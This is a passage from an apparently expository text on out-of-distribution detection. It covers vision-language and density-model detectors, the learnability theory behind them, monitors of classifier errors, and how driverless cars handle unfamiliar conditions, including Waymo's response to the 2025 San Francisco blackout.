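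The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from ImageNet. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators study each of these, with a third to help settle disagreements. They confirmed that 655 showed new objects, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 showed an ImageNet object, and the annotators couldn't settle the remaining 980. So there is sometimes no clear ground truth for whether an image shows a new object. A typical new object should also be easier to spot than those in the 655 images, because the people who built ImageNet had mislabelled every one of them.

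Detectors built on vision-language models take a different approach. These models, such as CLIP, learn from captioned pictures to measure how well an image matches a piece of text. A detector called NegLabel compares each image with the names of the classifier's own classes, $c$, and with a list of other names, $m$:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{\,\text{sim}(x,c)/0.01}}{\sum_c e^{\,\text{sim}(x,c)/0.01} + \sum_m e^{\,\text{sim}(x,m)/0.01}}$$

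If an image of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "goldfish", an ImageNet class, and 0.32 to "Denison barb" on the other list, the score is $1/(1+e^2)$, or 0.12, and the detector flags the image. If the list lacks the barb and the closest remaining name has a similarity of 0.25, the score is 0.99 and the detector treats the fish as familiar. Both calculations ignore all other names.

FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k depends heavily on the choice of names. Averaged over eight vision-language models, it was 74.6% with names chosen from a general dictionary to be unlike the ImageNet classes, 58.6% when a language model suggested 20 close relatives of each class, and 13.8% with the true names of the new objects. The best combination that didn't use the true names still had an FPR@95 of 51%.

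Objects very different from the known classes are much easier for these models to detect. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to separate photographs of birds, cars, food and pets from photographs of plants, places and textures. Their method uses a model that reads both images and text to propose names for classes outside the known ones. It averaged an FPR@95 of 1.43%, only slightly better than the 1.59% from using the largest logit alone.

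Detectors may make few errors on far sets partly because of the style of the images. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that newer detectors, including the energy score, flag artistic renderings of familiar objects more readily than ordinary photographs of new ones. In one example, three newer detectors each rated an image of a familiar object as more familiar than 99% of the new-object photographs. After a modest change in the image's appearance, which altered neither the correct label nor the network's answer, those figures fell to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore adds a "full-spectrum" test, which assesses detection together with the ability to generalise to altered images.

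### When new objects are rare

FPR@95 doesn't show how many alarms would be real, because that also depends on how often new objects turn up. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 photographs, of which 100 show new objects. The detector flags 5% of the photographs of familiar objects and 70% of those of new objects, which corresponds to an FPR@95 of 30%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
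| New | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,065 | 94,935 | 100,000 |

Only 70 of the 5,065 alarms, or about 1.4%, are for new objects. A person checking them would look at about 72 photographs for each new object found, and another 30 new objects would raise no alarm.

Catching more of the new objects barely raises the share of alarms that are real. With perfect detection, 100 of 5,095 alarms would be real, or about 2%. To make half the alarms real at a detection rate of 70%, the engineer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.07%. A stricter threshold can do that, but it would also miss more new objects, and FPR@95 doesn't show how many more.

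### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues distinguish doubt about an image's label from doubt about whether the image belongs to the training distribution. They also object to scores computed from features, because these measure distance from the training images only in the features that the network happened to learn.

Counting straight edges doesn't help to tell cats from dogs, so training on that task doesn't push the network to learn this feature. Without it, the aeroplane with many straight edges has a squared distance of only 0.25 from the cats, which makes it look like a fairly typical cat.

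Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because the network had only needed to separate cats from vehicles. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

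To find out how much of the error comes from missing features, they ran what they call an oracle experiment. They trained a linear classifier on four ImageNet networks' features for both familiar and new images, then tested it on further images of both kinds. A real detector never gets examples of the new images it will face, so this oracle classifier should do better than any real detector. It still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Even with features from a far larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1.

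Li and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this shortfall irreducible. The oracle uses a single flat boundary through the features, and a curved one might do better, but fitting a curved boundary would also require examples of the new images.

Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. A network computes hundreds of features, and the Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in all of them. The researchers looked for the main directions in which familiar and new images vary, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

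However, the best directions depended on the new images. The 32 that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of new object to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

Scores based on logits can make familiar images look new and new images look familiar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network divides its confidence among several labels even though the photograph is familiar. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also about as confident on pictures of striped textures, which were new, as on familiar images. Across 14 networks and three sets of new images, the softmax score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

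The paper then goes through the usual remedies:

- Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new object for a CIFAR-10 network, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. It also cost over 10% in accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, since it had trained the network to be unsure about a wide range of images.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only when the new objects resembled its training examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as something else but failed on hamsters and mice.
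- Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much the available data leave the network's parameters undetermined. With enough familiar data the parameters are fully determined and this uncertainty vanishes, but new objects still exist. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the amount of training data grew.

Models that estimate the probability of the image itself do not rely on a classifier, but Li and colleagues find that they fail in other ways.

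### Confidence far from the data

Ulmer and Cinà (2021) proved in *Know Your Limits* that overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs follows from the arithmetic of ReLU networks, a common type whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is a linear function of its input as long as the same units stay active. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with a different linear formula for the logits.

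The proof increases one input value without limit and keeps the others fixed. There are only finitely many regions, and the input can't return to one it has left, because each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. So beyond some point the input remains in a single region, where each logit rises or falls at a constant rate.

If the logit for "cat" rises by 0.5 per unit and the one for "dog" by 0.2, their difference grows by 0.3 per unit. If the logits start equal, the confidence in "cat" is 0.95 after 10 units, 0.998 after 20 and 0.9999997 after 50. In general, if the rates are all different and none is zero, the confidence in one class tends to 1 as the input moves further from the training data.

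Ulmer and Cinà extend the result to ensembles and to three other measures of uncertainty. Far from the data, each of these measures settles at a fixed value. This part of the theorem is weaker because the fixed value need not be low. The networks in an ensemble may settle on different classes, and a monitor could flag the disagreement. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the fixed value depends on the diversity of the ensemble.

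The theorem also concerns extreme values. A hospital record can contain one if, for instance, someone enters a blood test result in the wrong unit and makes it a thousand times too large. But pixel brightness has a maximum, so an ordinary photograph of a new object may be far from the limit that the proof describes. For photographs, the experiments of Li and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

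### The case for the detectors

Detectors are still useful. They run on an existing network, respond at once and need no labels for the images in use. Every real alarm about a new kind of object is worth having, because the classifier's answer is certain to be wrong. In the earlier example, only 1.4% of alarms were real, but just 0.1% of all photographs showed new objects, so a reviewer who checks flagged photographs finds new objects 14 times as often as one who checks at random. New objects also often come in bursts, for example after someone moves a camera. If 10% of the photographs show new objects, the same detector raises 7,000 real alarms and 4,500 false ones, so 61% are real.

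Li and colleagues' objections also apply most strongly to networks trained on a few classes. A network that has learned to distinguish thousands of kinds of object is likely to compute features that a network trained only on cats and dogs lacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps. In their tests of 54 networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tended to be better at detecting new objects.

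When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave vision-language models the true names of the new objects, the best model's FPR@95 fell to 6.0%, on images that had fooled ImageNet's own annotators. Its features must therefore distinguish most of these objects from the familiar classes, and the detector had lacked the right list of names. Li and colleagues similarly improved the Mahalanobis score by choosing directions to suit the new images. Both methods improved detection greatly by using information about what was new.

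Engineers often have some of that information. A biologist who sets up a wildlife camera can list the animals that might pass it, including those the classifier never learned. The list plays the same role as the assumptions that replace labels when estimating accuracy. Like those assumptions, it can be wrong, because an animal that isn't on the list may turn up.

### Whether novelty marks the competence boundary

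A perfect detector of new kinds of object would still miss the errors a classifier makes on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues tested a classifier on brightened photographs. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. They argue that a monitor should reject every input outside that scope, and that researchers should judge the monitor by the errors it catches.

The researchers tested how much the difference matters by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which was easy because they knew where each image came from. They used two networks, three familiar data sets, and nine sets of unfamiliar images for each data set: three with new classes, three with distortions such as blur, and three with adversarial changes, which are designed to make the network fail. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than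 7% of the network's errors in most experiments, all of them on familiar images. With distorted and adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The share of missed errors depends on how many new objects the test contains, and benchmarks contain a great many. In the example with 100 new objects among 100,000 photographs, suppose the classifier, like the one in the brightness test, gets 6.3% of the familiar photographs wrong. It would then make about 6,294 errors on familiar photographs and 100 on new ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only those 100, or 1.6% of all errors.

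A benchmark for novelty can also lead to the wrong choice of monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, one of which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. This monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out at detecting out-of-distribution images. Training images that the network had misclassified had made the boxes too large. Leaving these images out raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

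Some later work on monitoring follows this advice. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whether or not the images are in-distribution. Dario and colleagues describe novelty as at best a rough proxy for error.

As the brightened photographs showed, rejecting unfamiliar images can also discard correct answers. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) looked for the unfamiliar images that a classifier can still be trusted with. For example, they trained a network on photographs, paintings and sketches, then tested it on cartoons of the same kinds of object. Some cartoons look more like the training images than others. The network correctly classified all nine of the cartoons that a nearest-neighbour detector rated most familiar, and two of the nine rated least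 familiar.

The competence region contains every image whose unfamiliarity score $s$ is at or below a threshold $\alpha$. The method relies on accuracy falling steadily as $\alpha$ rises and the region takes in less familiar images. Müller and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. They ran 2,592 tests, one for each combination of nine classifiers, nine scores and 32 changes of setting. The table gives median results for two of the scores, with differences in accuracy in percentage points. The third column shows how much more accurate the classifier was on accepted images than on all the unfamiliar images, and the last column compares its accuracy on accepted images with its accuracy on familiar ones.

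| Unfamiliar images and score | Accepted | Against all unfamiliar images | Against familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art styles (PACS), neighbour | 66% | +11 | 0 |
| Art styles (PACS), softmax | 84% | +7 | −4 |
| Household objects (OfficeHome), neighbour | 82% | +8 | −13 |
| Household objects (OfficeHome), softmax | 84% | +8 | −12 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, neighbour | 37% | +32 | −8 |
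| Wildlife cameras in new places, softmax | 85% | +4 | −38 |

Lower scores went with higher accuracy, so unfamiliarity is useful evidence about errors. The nearest-neighbour score was far better than softmax on the wildlife cameras, where accuracy had fallen most. It did so by rejecting 63% of the photographs, although the threshold rejected only 5% of familiar ones. Every animal belonged to a class that the classifier had learned, so using the same score to look for new species would have produced hundreds of false alarms per thousand photographs.

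When the researchers added objects of unknown classes, which made up as much as a quarter of the test images, scores based on features improved more than those based on logits. The same detector may therefore work for finding both new classes and classification errors, but the two tasks may need different thresholds. An engineer looking for new species wants to accept a familiar animal in strange light even if the classifier will mislabel it, while one looking for errors wants to reject it.

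Setting the threshold for errors again requires labels. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, partly because this is easy to compute from labelled data. That is true in a laboratory, but Müller and colleagues point out that in use nobody has the curve showing how accuracy depends on the threshold, because computing it requires the right answers for the unfamiliar images.

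They tried to get around this by using familiar labelled images to estimate the chance of error at each score, then accepting only images whose estimated chance of error was no higher than the classifier's usual error rate. With one of the better scores, this kept accuracy at or above its level on familiar images in most settings, though often by rejecting most of the images. In a few settings accuracy still fell well below that level, because the relation between score and error had changed along with the images and the scores did not reveal the change.

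The results also vary widely around the medians in the table. For the wildlife cameras, accuracy on the images accepted by the nearest-neighbour score ranged from 36 points below the familiar level to 4 points above it in the middle 90% of cases, depending on the place and the classifier. If a new camera takes 1,000 photographs and the detector accepts 370, the scores can be the same whether 220 or 330 of those answers are right. To measure an accuracy near 85% to within 5 points, the biologist would have to label about 196 of the accepted photographs, chosen at random. To find the score at which accuracy drops below an acceptable level, the biologist would have to label a similar number in each band of scores. All the labelled photographs have to come from the new camera.

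## Density models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so a detector built on it can miss whatever makes an object new. A density model instead learns how probable images are from the training images, without class labels, and a detector can flag the improbable ones.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The model gives each point a density, meaning probability per unit of volume. Training raises the density at the training images, and since total probability is fixed at 1, this should leave less probability for all other points.

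### The house-number result

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested that expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that maps each image to a point in a simple bell-curve distribution. It also computes how much this mapping stretches or squeezes space, so it can calculate the image's density exactly. The researchers trained Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then scored pictures of house numbers from SVHN. They also trained it on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST.

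The table gives their results in bits per colour value, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| House numbers | House numbers, test images | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
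| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The model even assigned the house numbers higher densities than the photographs it had trained on, which averaged 3.386 bits per value. The gap between the house numbers and the test photographs was 1.075 bits per value. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical house number has about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical test photograph. A detector that flags low densities would miss the house numbers and flag the photographs first.

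The same thing happened with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code. Glow models trained on faces and on ImageNet also rated house numbers as more likely than their training data. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

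### High density with almost no probability

A model can assign an image a high density and still rarely produce images like it. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The densest point is the origin, where every value is 0. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The distance is therefore about $\sqrt{3072} = 55.4$, and about 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the origin.

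The density at the origin is $e^{1536}$ times the density at that distance, but very little of the volume is near the origin. The volume within a distance $r$ grows as $r^{3072}$, so halving the radius divides the volume by $2^{3072}$. If the origin represents a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but every sample looks like static.

Information theory has a name for the region where the samples are. The typical set contains the points whose negative log density is close to its average over samples, the entropy $H$:

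$$\bigl|-\log p(x) - H\bigr| \le \epsilon.$$

For the bell curves this becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl|\,\lVert x\rVert^2 - 3072\,\bigr| \le \epsilon$, which describes a thin shell at a distance of 55.4.

The figures for Glow allow a similar estimate for images of house numbers. If the model trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per value, typical images of them fill a volume of roughly $2^{2.057 \times 3072}$, counting each possible image as one unit. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gives these images a density of about $2^{-2.389 \times 3072}$. Their total probability under that model is the product, around $2^{-1020}$. The CIFAR-10 model can therefore rate every house number above its own training photographs and still never generate one. Its samples never looked like house numbers.

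### Why simple images score high

House numbers fill so little volume because they are simple pictures, mostly a digit on a smooth background. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the colour values in these pictures have roughly the same averages as those in CIFAR-10, but variances 11% to 21% lower. For a simplified version of Glow, they approximated the log density using its curvature and showed that lower variance around the same average leads to a higher density, whatever the model's parameters. Fading an image towards grey also raised its density, and images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per value.

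The lower variance of individual values probably explains only part of the gap. In a model with an independent bell curve for each value, it would account for only about 0.13 bits per value, and the gap was more than 1 bit. The relation between neighbouring pixels may account for much of the rest. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* shows that flows learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to the training images. A model that has learned that neighbouring pixels tend to match will give a smooth picture a high density, whatever the picture shows.

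### Changing the coordinates

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. If an invertible function $f$ re-encodes a value $x$, the new density is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|},$$

because stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space. Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. A second camera stores $x^3$ instead, which preserves all the information.

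| Brightness | Density of $x$ | Density of $x^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.74 |

A detector that flags low densities would flag dark pixels from the first camera and bright pixels from the second. The probability of a region doesn't depend on the format, so a brightness below 0.3 has a probability of 9% in both.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any distribution whose density is positive everywhere, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some invertible re-encoding makes each point's density equal to its score. Another re-encoding gives every point the same density, so neither low density nor a typicality test can single out any point in that format.

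They also built an example in ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, with colours spread over 1,000 units of colour space. About one in 1,000 is white, and all the white pixels fall within a single unit, so their density matches that of the near-black ones. One in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, also within one unit. People looking at the picture notice the white pixels, but a detector that uses the exact density flags only the dark grey ones.

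Cameras, compression and resizing all transform images, and nobody chooses those transformations to ensure that low density indicates an unfamiliar image.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio removes the dependence on coordinates by dividing by a second density. It scores an image by $p(x)/p_{\text{bg}}(x)$, where the background density $p_{\text{bg}}$ describes where unfamiliar images might come from. Re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. If the background is the true distribution of the unfamiliar images, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more of them at the same false alarm rate.

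For a typical image of a house number, the Glow model trained on house numbers needs 0.332 fewer bits per value than the one trained on CIFAR-10, or 1,020 fewer bits for the whole image. That is overwhelming evidence that the image is a house number rather than a CIFAR-10 image, but training a model on house numbers requires the engineer to know in advance what to look for.

In practice, researchers have to guess at the background. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a background model on perturbed copies of the training data, and others have used a general image compressor, which corrects for how simple an image is. That correction helps detect images of house numbers, but when new objects are as complex as the familiar ones, it changes the scores of both by about the same amount. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and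 Ranganath (2021) acknowledge that such methods have succeeded on benchmarks, but argue that each choice of background improves detection of some new images and worsens detection of others, so comparing methods makes sense only after someone specifies which new images matter.

### Typicality tests

In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging images whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. Their test averages the negative log densities of a batch of images and measures how far this average is from that of the training set. To set the threshold, they drew many batches from familiar images kept out of training and chose a value that about 1% of those batches would exceed. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged.

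| Glow trained on | New images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test works well when all the images in a batch come from the same new source, but a classifier usually has to decide about one image at a time, and the test does much worse on batches of two. Some cases stayed hard even with large batches. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. When Glow was trained on faces, the densities of CIFAR-10 images matched those of familiar faces so closely that no threshold could separate them.

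In the bell-curve example, a point with every value equal to 1 is exactly $\sqrt{3072}$ from the origin, so it passes the distance test as perfectly typical. As a picture, it is a uniform colour slightly brighter than grey, and no sample would look like that. A test of the average value would reject it, because the average of 3,072 values has a standard deviation of only 0.018 and this point's average is 1. But the plain grey image, with an average of 0, would pass that test. Li and colleagues argue that choosing distance over some other property is therefore arbitrary.

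### Whether the test or the model is at fault

If typicality is the right explanation, the model may be accurate and the mistake is using density as the test. Zhang and colleagues think the model is more likely to be wrong. The typicality explanation assumes that house numbers can have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, but nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, however many samples they took. The true density of a house number should therefore be zero, and a perfect model would detect every one.

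The error needn't be large. By the earlier estimate, Glow gives house numbers a total probability of only about $2^{-1020}$. Reassigning that probability correctly would not measurably change how well the model fits photographs, so ordinary training provides almost no signal to correct it. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) found much larger errors in an experiment where the true distribution was known. Only about 40% of the samples from each learned model fell in the true distribution's typical set, although the learned models' typical sets contained almost all the real samples.

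Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the true density at an image of a house number is zero. They correctly point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes the density positive everywhere, so their theorem applies. But with slight noise, the density at a house number would still be extraordinarily small in ordinary pixel coordinates, so an error in the model better explains this particular result. Their argument matters more for new images that could plausibly, though rarely, appear in the training distribution.

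When the distributions do overlap, a more accurate density model can be worse at detecting new data. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it is the same at −2 as at 2. A badly wrong model centred on −3 gives 0.92, the best possible, because its density falls steadily in the direction of the new data.

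Li and colleagues found the same conflict in networks. When they made the density model behind the Mahalanobis detector fit the ImageNet features progressively worse, detection improved at every step. Among flows of different sizes trained on faces, the ones that fitted faces best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

Newer generative models have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a large diffusion model, using its error at removing noise from images in place of a density. This measure worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's plant images but failed badly on textures.

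Researchers are still proposing repairs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses entropy to address the problem. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that earlier repairs, including likelihood ratios and typicality, reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a density model built from many small connected parts and keeps each part's response, but it too tests batches instead of single images.

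Generative models can also be useful without a density estimate. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* compares scans with a model's reconstructions of them. The differences located the anomalies that had made a liver-segmentation model fail, which shows a radiologist where to look.

### When detection is learnable

Zhang and colleagues proved that for every test based on a single score, there is some new distribution against which the test does no better than guessing, even if the tester knows the familiar distribution exactly. For example, suppose a density test scores a single roll of a die by its probability under a fair die. Every roll scores 1/6, so the test can't distinguish a fair die from a loaded one that always lands on six.

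Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, asked when a learner can succeed. The learner receives $n$ labelled familiar images and no new ones. It must produce a rule $h$ that assigns every image to a known class or to an extra class for new objects. In use, an unknown share $\alpha$ of the images is new, so the rule's error is

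$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{new}}(h).$$

Fang and colleagues fix a set of allowed rules and a collection of possible pairs of familiar and new distributions. Detection is learnable if one learner $A$, given training images $S$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[R_\alpha(A(S)) - \inf_h R_\alpha(h)\bigr] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every pair in the collection and every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In words, with enough familiar images the learner must come as close as anyone likes to the best allowed rule, whatever the new images are and however common they are.

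The training images are the same whatever $\alpha$ is, so a learner can succeed only if some allowed rule is nearly the best both for familiar images alone ($\alpha = 0$) and for new images alone ($\alpha = 1$).

This condition can fail when the distributions overlap. Suppose a detector measures only whether an image is dark or bright. Half of the familiar images are dark and half are bright, while all the unfamiliar ones are bright. Any dark image must be familiar, so the rule only has to classify the bright ones.

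| Share of new images | Error if it accepts bright images | Error if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The right choice depends on the share of new images, and the training images contain no information about that share. A learner could compromise by flagging 42% of bright images at random, but its error would then be about 15 percentage points above the best in both rows, even if it trained on a million more familiar images.

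AUROC doesn't depend on the share of new images, but Fang and colleagues prove impossibility results for it too. In the bell-curve example, new data centred on −2 instead of 2 would require the opposite ranking, and the familiar data can't show which ranking to use.

Even without overlap, detection is not always learnable. For rules based on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a large enough training set contains nearly all the familiar inputs, and the learner can flag the rest. Otherwise, the learner has to extrapolate from its examples to where the familiar region ends. The number of possible images of CIFAR-10's size is finite, but it is $256^{3072}$, so no data set will come close to covering the familiar ones.

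Restricting the possible distributions gives more useful guarantees. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for detection to be learnable, which they call compatibility. Roughly, for each familiar distribution, a single rule must come close to the lowest error on the familiar images and on every kind of new image allowed. They conclude that detection is learnable for images when the new ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, which benchmarks call the "far" case, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

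The impossibility theorems concern guarantees across a whole collection of possibilities, not whether a particular detector will fail on a particular kind of image. An engineer who expects house numbers can still build an excellent detector for them. But a good result on house numbers guarantees nothing about other new images unless the engineer can justify an assumption about how those images differ from the familiar ones.

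Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues require one error bound $\varepsilon(n)$ to hold for every allowed pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the number of training images required depend on the distributions. The learner then succeeds with enough training images, but an engineer who doesn't know the distribution of new images may be unable to tell how many are enough.

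## Driverless cars and robots in unfamiliar conditions

A driverless car that meets something unfamiliar can't simply pass the decision to a person and wait, as an image classifier can, because the car is already moving and stopping in the road can cause harm. Engineers therefore limit in advance where and when the car may drive itself. The written list of permitted conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD), and the car or its operator has to detect when the car is about to leave it.

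### Limits that a car can check

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one such list in its report on a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's test cars could drive themselves there on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, on ordinary roads but not highways, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. Uber set no limits on lighting.

The software enforced the map limit, but the operator was responsible for judging the weather. The software would start only on a mapped route, and it kept checking the car's position by comparing laser measurements of the surroundings with the map. It sounded an alert before the car left the mapped area. If the operator didn't take over, it sounded another and slowed the car.

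A car can check rain, temperature, speed and road type by comparing a value from an instrument or a map with a limit, much as a monitor checks weather and position before an aircraft lands. None of these checks needs labels. But no instrument measures whether the car's network has learned to recognise the kind of object ahead.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain the difference between leaving the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a car is designed for, and meeting something the network has not learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because engineers tuned its training for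 the best overall score. A map would show that the car was in China, but both European cases meet every written condition of the ODD. If a car is meant to drive anywhere, in any conditions, its ODD is the whole world, so checking the written limits can never reveal a problem.

Regulators have relied mainly on the written limits. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars made manufacturers certify that a car could not drive itself outside its declared ODD. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 for cars that keep to their lane without the driver's help, requires the system to detect when it must hand back control, and to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. Neither rule specifies how often a car must detect an object of an unknown kind. The NTSB noted in its report on the Tempe crash that the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving, and that developers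 could choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power in San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Fortune (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power, and Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), puts the outage at nearly one-third of the city. Fortune also reported that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

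Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the problem grew as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo eventually paused the service and had the cars pull over and park.

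The figure of 7,000 must be a count of successful crossings, since San Francisco has far fewer traffic signals than that. Without the number of requests for help, readers can't tell whether the cars asked at one dark signal in a hundred or at one in three. Even 7,000 crossings without a mistake would support only a claim that mistakes occur at fewer than about 1 crossing in 2,300. The evidence is weaker than that because crossings made on one evening in the same city aren't fully independent.

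Other sources have supplied some of the missing information. In January 2026 a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A later filing by San Francisco cites data Waymo had shared on stopped cars, as well as three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. The city cautions that its own records can't give a complete picture.

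Emergency dispatchers also faced delays when they called Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called that hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests from its cars, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

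### When every car asks at once

Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 cars on the road and ten remote workers, each of whom answers one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every two hours, so the workers receive 500 requests an hour, which they can handle.

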